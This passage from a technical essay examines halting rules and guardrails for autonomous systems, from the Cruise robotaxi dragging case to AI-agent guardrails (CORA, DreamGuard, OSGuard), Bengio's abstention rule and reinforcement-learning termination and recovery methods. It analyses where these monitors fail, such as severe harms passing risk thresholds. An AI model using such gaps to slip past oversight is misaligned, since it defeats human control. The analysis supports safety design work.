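The car could have made an emergency stop instead. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that software errors led the car to drive on. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Koopman adds that the software classified the crash as a side impact.

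A different halting rule ended the drag. One of the wheels began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected this as a fault in the car's motion and gradually stopped the car over the next three seconds. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, but without this rule the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The crash shows why a planner can't always assign a fixed loss to stopping. Pulling over does little harm after a scrape, but it can be disastrous if someone is trapped under the car. Suppose that staying in the lane causes an average loss of 5 by blocking traffic, while moving causes a loss of 10,000 if someone is trapped and no loss otherwise. Moving is then better only if the chance of a trapped person is below 1 in 2,000. If the software estimates a 99% chance that nobody is there, the car should still stay where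 it is.

Koopman argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote operator. Cruise's operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

Staying in place can also cause harm. Cruise's taxis had previously blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged a design in which the taxis moved out of the way quickly.

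Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits. The company then recalled 950 vehicles, shut down its public robotaxi service for an extended period and cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman thinks the main reason for the shutdown was arguably Cruise's failure to be open about the dragging, rather than the crash itself.

### CORA: counting harms without measuring them

AI agents that operate phones and computers can also do damage that is hard to undo, such as sending money to the wrong person. CORA, the guardrail that scores each tap or swipe by a phone-operating agent, lets the user choose a risk budget α and calculates the threshold from past examples.

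The examples are n proposed actions, each labelled 1 if carrying it out would be harmful and 0 if not. A model gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues then choose the highest threshold τ that satisfies

(h(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where h(τ) is the number of harmful examples that score τ or less and would therefore go ahead. With 999 examples and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine harmful actions. If future actions resemble the examples, the average rate of harmful actions that go ahead will also stay within the budget.

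This calculation doesn't account for severity. Mistaken transfers of $5 and $50,000 each count as one harm. Training gives harmful examples extra weight because they are rare, but the weight is the same for all of them. If the model's scores are too low for the largest transfers, those could be among the nine.

The formula can also disable the guardrail. If only 8 of the 999 examples are harmful, even a threshold of 1, which lets every action through, gives 9/1,000, or 0.9%, and stays within the budget. A user worried about rare disasters would therefore need a budget well below the overall rate of harmful proposals.

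Feng and colleagues' formula limits the harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions, including those the guardrail stops. They say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful on average, but the share among actions carried out can be higher. If the guardrail allows 500 of 1,000 proposed actions and 10 of those 500 are harmful, the rate is 1% of proposals but 2% of actions carried out.

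Feng and colleagues tested CORA on a benchmark they built of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. They report that CORA met its risk target and balanced safety, helpfulness and interruptions better than the alternatives. The target limits the number of harms, so meeting it doesn't show how severe they were.

### DreamGuard: pass, hold or block

A series of actions that each look harmless can also cause harm. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. The paper's guardrail keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts the state that its next action would lead to. It uses this prediction to score immediate hazards and accumulating risk separately.

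The training label for an immediate hazard is 1 or 0. The label for accumulating risk is higher for steps closer to the hazard. Within a set number of steps before it, the label is

exp(−(k − 1)/ρ),

where k is the number of steps left and ρ controls how quickly the label falls. If ρ is 2, the label is 1 one step before the hazard, 0.37 three steps before and 0.14 five steps before. The score therefore reflects how near the hazard is, but not how much damage it would do.

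DreamGuard averages the second score over time in two ways and combines the results with the immediate-hazard score, so that several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. For example, if the three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 and all have full weight, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.61. The guardrail then chooses between three responses:

- It blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold.
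- Otherwise, it holds the action if the combined score reaches a second threshold.
- It lets any other action pass.

Lin and colleagues set both of DreamGuard's thresholds using only safe runs, based on how often safe behaviour would trigger a false alarm. The size of the harms DreamGuard might miss has no effect on either threshold. CORA's threshold depends instead on how many harmful examples would get through.

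DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs that tested accumulating risk, and each check took 25 milliseconds on average. In live tests, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility, which Lin and colleagues call the best balance among the guardrails they compared. All the safety figures count runs or actions, so a guardrail that missed only the most severe cases could score as well as one that missed the same number of mild ones.

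### OSGuard: judging an action and finishing a task

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether guardrails can keep computer-operating agents safe during ordinary tasks. In the first part of the benchmark, a guardrail sees the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and must classify the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Human annotators labelled 80 of the 324 examples as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe.

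The labels partly account for severity. An action is labelled unsafe only if it would cause or materially enable a consequential side effect that the task doesn't require, such as exposing private data or changing the wrong file. An off-task action that creates no material risk is labelled unrelated. But the unsafe category has no grades, so overwriting one document counts the same as deleting a whole archive.

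The best guardrail classified 79.9% of the examples correctly. It did substantially worse on actions from the second part of the benchmark, which has 45 complete tasks. The user's instruction in each task is harmless and can be carried out safely, but the computer contains something that makes an unsafe shortcut tempting, such as an extra file or a protected setting.

| Result over 45 tasks | No guardrail | Best guardrail |
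|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |

The guardrail reduced the number of unsafe completions by two but didn't increase the number of safe ones. With only 45 tasks, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If DreamGuard stops the agent just before it creates the public link, the internal file stays private but remains in the wrong folder. The three systems do different things after a stop, and none of them fully accounts for harm the stop itself might cause.

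| | Does severity enter the score? | What happens after a stop? | Is the stop assumed to be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | No, harm is either 0 or 1 | A second model tells the agent to abort, ask the user or reconsider | Yes, because any action that the guardrail stops counts as zero harm |
| DreamGuard | No, only likelihood and nearness | A hold leads to a cautious intervention, and a block prevents the action | Yes, because the labels cover only harm from carrying on |
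| OSGuard | Only as a minimum for "unsafe" | The agent can still finish the task if it finds a safe route | Partly, because an unfinished task can't count as an unsafe completion |

CORA's second model could still take severity into account after the first model stops an action. It receives the screen, the proposed action and the risk score, then explains what is wrong and chooses the response. It could, for example, treat a large transfer differently from a small one. But it only receives actions that the first model has stopped, so it can't intervene in a severe case that scored below the threshold.

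The last row of the table describes a gap in how OSGuard measures harm. OSGuard defines an unsafe completion as one that achieves the user's goal but breaks a safety condition. This excludes runs in which a guardrail stops the agent after it has damaged a protected file but before it has finished the task.

Timing has a similar effect on robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares guardrails for household robots in a simulator. A guardrail that checks each movement just before it happens has the most information about the situation, but by the time it steps in, the robot has already carried out part of the plan. If it stops a robot that has just turned on a hob, for example, the hob may stay on. A guardrail that checks the whole plan in advance avoids this problem but has to predict the consequences with less information.

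Some guardrails return feedback so that the agent can propose another action. Wang and colleagues note that this can save the task, but that it takes time and the agent may still have an unsafe plan after repeated attempts. Each new proposal is another chance for an unsafe plan to get past the guardrail, as in the earlier example of the planner that proposed 100 plans.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

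When stopping is itself risky, a system can compare the danger of acting with the danger of not acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Scientist AI, a design built around a model that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail uses the model to estimate the probability that a proposed action, such as answering a question, would cause specific harms.

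The guardrail makes the system abstain if

logit P(harm | act) − logit P(harm | abstain) > α, where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The left-hand side measures how much acting would raise the odds of harm. If α is ln 2, or about 0.69, an action may at most double the odds.

| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Highest chance allowed if it acts |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
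| 50% | 67% |

This comparison matters because abstaining can be risky. If an AI system controlling a machine stops sending commands, the machine may be left in a dangerous state. If the chance of harm is 5% when the system abstains and 4% when it acts, a fixed limit of 1% would block the action and leave people at greater risk, whereas the relative limit would allow it.

However, the relative limit tolerates larger increases in risk when the situation is already dangerous. In the table, acting can add only one chance in a million to the risk in the safest case but 17 percentage points in the most dangerous one. The rule also doesn't require the system to act when acting would be safer. Bengio and colleagues say that abstaining can trigger a safe fallback policy, but someone still has to design that policy. The comparison also depends on how accurately the model estimates what happens if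 the system does nothing, and a machine can badly misjudge the situation it has stopped in, as Cruise's software did.

A limit on each query doesn't control the combined effect of many answers. If ten answers each doubled the odds of the same harm, each could pass the limit, but together they would raise the odds by a factor of 1,024. A one-in-a-million probability of harm would become about one in a thousand.

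Bengio and colleagues therefore define a separate limit for the whole deployment. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a system-level threshold, A_safe. They use this threshold in their proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, not to halt the system while it runs. The proof relies on assumptions about the training process and on dangerous predictors being rare, since such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries.

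The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Excluding such mistakes matters for severe cases because a predictor may have been trained on few examples of the worst harms.

### Can the definition of harm include severity?

Labels of 0 and 1 can still account for severity, because designers decide what counts as a 1. If they define harm as a death or the loss of someone's savings, even a simple probability score gives the guardrail information about severe cases. The proof by Bengio and colleagues is meant for harms that require many coordinated failures and couldn't easily happen by chance. OSGuard's labels similarly leave out minor effects.

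Counting only harms above a set level of severity works well for separating trivial harms from serious ones. But it treats all harms above that level the same, and setting the level high leaves moderate harms uncontrolled. A designer could set a separate probability limit for each of several categories of harm, such as 1% for minor harms and one in 100,000 for catastrophes.

The stricter limit would need far more data. In CORA's formula, the extra 1 in the numerator means the number of examples, n, must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the limit, even if none of the examples is harmful. A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 examples, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. With fewer examples, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the guardrail would have to stop everything.

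Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, measures severity directly instead. His proposed system simulates many possible futures for each policy and rejects any policy that fails either of two tests:

- The estimated probability of breaking a constraint must be at most ε.
- The estimated CVaR must be at most κ.

It then compares the remaining policies by expected utility. The second test can reject a policy whose possible losses are very large, even if they are rare enough to pass the first test. A CVaR limit rejected plan B in this way in the earlier comparison of two plans.

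If the simulations happen to miss the severe case, as the delivery robot's 500 samples often missed the collision, both estimates leave it out and the policy could still pass.

Duffey also argues that every guardrail requires a value judgement about how many false alarms to accept to protect against rare catastrophes. In his system, the institution that sets ε and κ makes this judgement. A 0-or-1 label involves a similar judgement, but the designer makes it when deciding what counts as harm, and it may be less visible to the person who later chooses the risk budget.

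## How can a halting rule be designed so that severe scenarios are not neglected?

The designer can make the penalty for stopping rise with the severity of the scenario, so that the planner is rewarded for making the worst outcomes less bad. This works only if the planner simulates those scenarios enough to estimate their losses. Neither the penalty nor the simulations teach the machine what to do when a stop fails, so it needs separate training for that.

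### A stop cost that rises with severity

In the earlier example with three scenarios, every stop cost 100. Suppose the planner instead charges 100 plus 10% of the amount by which the predicted loss exceeds 100. A stop in the major scenario still costs 100, because the loss there is exactly 100. In the extreme scenario, where the loss would have been 5,000, a stop now costs

100 + 0.1 × (5,000 − 100) = 590.

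At a probability of 0.002, the extreme scenario contributes 1.18 to the expected loss instead of 0.2, and its share of the total rises from 5% to 23%.

The planner would also get 1.18 by assuming that the stop fails one time in ten, and the two methods agree for any fraction. Let D be the stop cost at the limit, L the loss without a stop and q the fraction of the excess that the planner charges. A scenario with probability p then contributes

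p[D + q(L − D)].

This is the earlier formula for an unreliable stop, with q in place of the failure rate f.

The designer can therefore set q to the failure rate of the stop. If the stop fails only 1% of the time but q is 10%, the planner will accept a delay of up to 0.5 to halve the extreme loss, although halving it saves only 0.05. A designer who doubts the measured failure rate might still want that margin. But if the planner's model already includes failed stops, adding the charge counts those failures twice. If the modelled failure rate and q are both 10%, the planner behaves as if the stop failed 19% of the time.

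A rising penalty saves less computing time than a fixed cap, because the planner must also calculate how far the loss would exceed D. The designer can reduce this work with a few broad bands of severity, each with its own penalty, but the planner then ignores differences in severity within a band.

Few experiments have tested penalties that depend on severity. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) suggests giving each type of failure its own penalty, since a robot that breaks a wine glass does more harm than one that pushes a block out of reach. The paper does not study this idea. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar on a drone, making the crash penalty depend on speed, but the penalty proved hard to learn from. A designer can also account for severity by limiting expected loss or CVaR, which separated plan A from plan B earlier.

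### Raising the chance of a stop gradually

Another option is to make the stop itself depend on severity. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", trained a four-legged robot under a rule that becomes more likely to end the reward as a violation gets larger. For each constraint i, let c⁺ᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit. The probability of termination at each step is

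δ = maxᵢ pᵢ^max × min(c⁺ᵢ / cᵢ^max, 1),

where cᵢ^max is a moving average of the largest violation in each batch of training data, and pᵢ^max is a ceiling that the designer chooses.

Suppose a motor should apply at most 3 N·m, its largest recent violations average 2 N·m above that limit, and δ is capped at 0.25. Exceeding the limit by 1 N·m gives δ = 0.125, and exceeding it by 2 N·m gives δ = 0.25. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ instead of stopping at random, so ten steps in a row at δ = 0.125 leave about 26% of the later reward.

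The simulation continues during a violation, so the robot can get more reward by reducing the violation even before it is back within the limit. The training data include these attempts, which partly fill the gap in experience that early termination leaves.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the gradual rule in simulation on flat ground, giving the robot more than 60 constraints, including limits on torque, joint speed and contact force. A version that ended all reward at any violation earned no reward, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint. The gradual version earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a competing method that penalised violations.

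The ceiling was 1 for constraints that the robot should never violate, such as those on body collisions. For the others, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot explore early on. The trained robot then crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in the real world, succeeding in 79% of attempts.

However, the rule still caps δ, so in the motor example an excess of 200 N·m would also give δ = 0.25. A single huge violation can also weaken the penalty for ordinary ones by raising the moving average. If each new batch has a weight of 5%, one violation of 200 N·m raises the average from 2 to 11.9. The value of δ for an excess of 1 N·m then falls from 0.125 to 0.021 until the average comes back down.

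Because the rule divides each violation by its own recent maximum, it also removes differences in severity between hazards. Only the ceilings can restore these differences, and a ceiling of 1 is just four times a ceiling of 0.25. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) adds that the penalty for violating several constraints at once is no greater than the penalty for the worst violation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies the method to spacecraft, treats this as an advantage because designers can add constraints without retuning the others.

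Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a rule without a fixed ceiling can fail to reflect severity. In their main version, the process survives each step with probability e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how strict the rule is. They prove that the overall probability of survival can stay the same while the expected total violation grows without limit.

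Once the process is almost certain to stop, a larger violation hardly changes overall survival. Suppose 1% of runs involve a violation and λ is 0.2. If the violations in each of those runs add up to 10, overall survival is about 99.1%. If they add up to 1,000, it is 99.0%, although the expected total violation is 100 times higher.

Milosevic and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a limit on total cost. It often reduced violations while keeping reward competitive, but in one driving task a version with fixed strictness either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. They recommend other methods when a designer must guarantee that the machine never takes certain actions.

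### Two side effects of gradual stops

As with any stop, an agent with negative rewards may seek gradual termination, like the robot 20 steps from its goal. *SoloParkour* (2024), a successor to *CaT*, describes a simple safeguard that adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero.

The agent may also avoid a region it must enter to complete its task. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) examines spacecraft docking, where exceeding 0.05 m/s within half a metre of the target counts as a violation. Almost any approach therefore risks termination, which the agent can avoid by hovering just outside that distance.

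Arora and colleagues calculate that if a spacecraft at the dock faces a 30% chance of termination at each step, hovering is the better choice unless docking earns more than about 43 times as much per step. In tests with the original method, a small satellite entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. They added a separate measure of success that the termination probability doesn't reduce. The satellite then docked in 79.4% of episodes, and its compliance with the constraints fell only from 97.1% to 94.5%.

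In a severe scenario, a machine may have to enter a dangerous area to limit the damage. A rescue robot that loses reward near a fire, for example, could learn to wait outside. A separate reward for the rescue would counter this, as the success measure did for docking.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

A halting rule can also hand control to another policy. Eysenbach and colleagues train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return the machine to its starting condition. Before each action, the system checks the reset policy's value estimate. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is the estimated probability that the reset will work. If it is below a threshold, the system performs what they call an early abort, cancelling the action and switching to the reset policy.

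The limit moves outwards as the reset policy improves, because the system lets the forward policy go wherever the reset policy can probably return from. The reset policy also trains from increasingly difficult positions.

In a simulated pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot on a cliff, it earned more reward with about a tenth as many resets. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, and that it treats all manual resets as equally bad.

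In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) deal with the first problem by collecting examples of violations in advance. In their navigation tasks, they did this by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. They used the examples to train a safety critic, which predicts the probability of a future violation, and a recovery policy, which tries to reduce that probability. During the task, the recovery policy takes over when the critic's estimate for the next action exceeds a set limit.

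Performance was much worse without this early training on the examples, whereas turning off later updates to the critic and recovery policy reduced it less. In a task of lifting a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation. Their method did 2 to 20 times better than the next best one in six simulated tasks, and 3 times better with a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the system had usually detected the danger but failed to prevent the violation. The researchers suggest that the system could call a human supervisor when it detects danger, which would help only if the person had time to act.

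The method scores every violation as 1, regardless of severity. The recovery policy would therefore choose a 1% chance of crushing someone's hand over a 2% chance of scratching a table. Giving each violation its own loss would fix this in principle, but Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a score of 0 or 1 partly because it is easier to specify.

The recovery policy also intervenes while the task policy is learning. When it does, the system trains the task policy on the action it proposed, paired with the result of the recovery action. This is much like the record of overrides from which Q-learning learned to avoid the whisky. The robot rarely completed its task without this relabelling. The task policy therefore learns how the intervention turns out, but not how bad the outcome would have been without it. A recovery policy can thus make the machine more competent near the limit without giving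 severe scenarios more weight in the task policy.

More recent robots use similar designs. Chane-Sane and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2024 in which legged robots learned a recovery policy alongside their walking policy.

### Training beyond the limit

Episodes in *Recovery RL* end at a violation, so its recovery policy learns to prevent violations but not to limit the damage afterwards. In a simulator, the designer can let the episode continue without hurting anyone. In one form of this, which Milosevic and colleagues call virtual termination, the agent stops earning task reward but keeps acting. The designer can also start some episodes beyond the limit, for example with a robot already on the ground.

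The agent then needs an incentive to limit harm in those states. If it receives no reward after a violation whatever it does, the extra experience won't teach it to reduce the harm. A separate recovery policy could instead receive a penalty for each unit of further damage, which would also make it rank the most damaging outcomes as the worst.

If the stop fails one time in ten, recovery training that halves the loss from a failed stop cuts the extreme scenario's contribution from 1.18 to 0.68.

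The most relevant evidence is the earlier test by Yang and colleagues, in which a grace period helped a humanoid robot recover. Removing the error threshold entirely made the robot worse at its main task, so the designer should limit how much training happens beyond the threshold. The simulator also has to be realistic beyond that point, and one that reproduces walking well may be inaccurate about broken parts or a person trapped under a wheel.

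### Reserving simulations for rare scenarios

A planner that rarely simulates a severe scenario can't estimate its loss reliably, whatever the stop cost. In 1,000 ordinary runs of the three-scenario example, the extreme scenario appears about twice, and there is a 14% chance that it doesn't appear at all. According to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), the relative error in estimating a small probability p from m runs is about

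1/√(mp).

This is 71% for 1,000 runs. Reducing it to 10% would take 50,000.

With importance sampling, the planner can reserve 20% of its runs for the extreme scenario, which gives it about 200 examples. Each gets a weight of 0.002/0.2, or 0.01, so together they count as much as the two examples that ordinary sampling would produce on average. The other runs each get a weight of about 1.25.

Reserved runs help little with a fixed stop cost, because all 200 would return the same figure, 100. They become useful if the simulation continues past the stop to estimate the full loss and the planner charges part of it. The 20% share also fits the 10% charge well. The extreme scenario then accounts for 23% of the expected loss, so sampling in proportion to probability times loss would give it 23% of the runs.

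Luo and colleagues tested importance sampling on a problem with two doors. A tiger is behind the right-hand door 1% of the time, and opening that door when the tiger is there loses 10,000. Their method learned to place the tiger there in 60% of its samples. It made nearly optimal choices with 32 sampled scenarios. The same planner without importance sampling still did worse with 500.

They also simulated a vehicle driving among six pedestrians, with 15,000 trials for each planner. They boosted three rare events by hand:

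- a pedestrian suddenly changes direction
- a distracted pedestrian walks into the vehicle
- the vehicle fails to slow down for several steps in a row.

The collision rate was nearly four times lower than with ordinary sampling, with little change in travel time. Raising the collision penalty did not reduce collisions much. This suggests a higher stop penalty may do little by itself if the planner rarely samples the scenarios it applies to.

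The third event is especially relevant to halting rules because it is a failed stop. Designers can reserve runs for stop failures as well as for the original hazard. This tests the case where the hazard occurs and the stop fails, which is when severity matters.

Importance sampling can also miss very rare events. Luo and colleagues learned their sampling distributions from 50,000 simulations of the ordinary planner. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per simulation would have about a 5% chance of appearing at all, so the method would probably not learn to sample it more often. Choosing the distribution by hand isn't always better. In a version of Pac-Man, the planner scored 317 with a hand-made distribution, about the same as without importance sampling, and 327 with a learned one.

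If the designer doesn't know which rare events to boost, importance splitting may help. *ARES* (2016) uses this idea to build plans in stages, each closer to a rare outcome. For example, if three successive stages have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, each given the one before, the outcome has a probability of 0.002, but no stage requires estimating a probability below 0.1. The method requires a measure of closeness to the outcome, so it doesn't help with failures that give no warning.

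Some newer planners record more about the losses they find. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) describes a tree search that stores a whole distribution of results for each action, not only the average, so the worst results can guide the search. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) reports lower tail risk than ordinary planning in benchmark tests and gives error bounds that depend on how small a tail the planner considers. These methods make better use of the severe outcomes a planner samples, but they don't ensure that it samples any.

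### Where to set the limit

A lower limit stops the machine earlier, when a stop is more likely to work, but it also causes more stops in mild scenarios. Suppose lowering the limit from 100 to 20 in the three-scenario example cuts the failure rate in the extreme scenario from 10% to 1%. That scenario's contribution falls from 1.18 to 0.30. But the machine also stops in the minor scenario, which raises the minor scenario's contribution from 2 to 10. The change adds 8 and removes only about 0.9, so it would be worthwhile only if the loss in the extreme scenario were above about 45,000.

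A milder response at the lower limit could largely avoid this drawback. The machine might slow down at 20 and stop at 100, like a hold-or-block guardrail with separate thresholds for caution and for a full stop.

Training results also suggest that designers should test several thresholds. In a small grid test, Eysenbach and colleagues raised the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 and cut manual resets by 78%, without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a related test, they combined several value estimates and aborted if any of them, or their average, was below the threshold. With a high threshold, the agent explored too little to solve the task.

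A halting rule can use a looser risk limit in simulated training than in deployment. The learner then gains experience of states that the stricter limit should normally keep it out of, which is valuable when the deployed rule halts the system late.

### When the severity estimate is poor

A severity-dependent charge is accurate only if the predicted loss is accurate, and the worst scenarios usually have the least data. Suppose the extreme scenario's average loss of 5,000 comes from a 99% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing 401,000. A planner with only two examples of the scenario has a 98% chance of missing the larger loss and estimating the severity at 1,000. The stop cost is then 190 instead of 590, and the scenario contributes only 0.38. With 200 examples, the chance of missing the larger loss is still 13%.

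Overestimating the extreme loss can make the planner far too cautious. If it estimates the loss at 50,000, the scenario contributes about 10 and outweighs everything else. A fixed stop cost avoids the effects of both overestimates and underestimates because it doesn't depend on the estimated loss above the limit. This makes it a reasonable choice when the stop is very reliable and little is known about how severe the worst cases could be.

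The optimizer's curse can also arise in a new way when penalties rise with predicted severity. If several plans exceed the limit, the planner will favour those whose severity it has underestimated. One precaution is to set a minimum penalty for each type of harm, so that a low prediction can't make a possible death count the same as minor property damage.

Another approach is to use several predictors. In the pushing task, Eysenbach and colleagues found that a system with a single value network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets, while larger groups of networks did better. The researchers think the main benefit was less biased predictions in unfamiliar states. But if all the predictors lack examples of the same disaster, they may make the same wrong prediction.

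### Choosing between the designs

For a planner with a good simulator, a rising stop penalty and reserved simulations are best used together, since each has little effect without the other. For a system that learns by trial, training beyond the limit is probably more urgent, because a higher stop penalty alone gives it no practice in acting after a failed stop.

| Design | What it restores | What it costs | Evidence |
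|---|---|---|---|
| Stop cost that rises with severity | Weight in the objective | Loss estimates beyond the limit | Mainly calculation, with few direct tests |
| Gradual termination | Some weight, up to a cap, and experience of violations | Tuning, and a risk that the agent avoids necessary work | Simulated and real legged robots, and spacecraft docking |
| Recovery policy | Competence near the limit | A second policy and examples of violations | Simulated tasks and a surgical robot, with all violations counted equally |
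| Training beyond the limit | Competence after a failed stop | Training time and a realistic simulator | One fairly direct comparison on a humanoid robot |
| Reserved simulations | Effort | Knowledge of which events to boost and how likely they are | Several simulated tasks, including driving among pedestrians |
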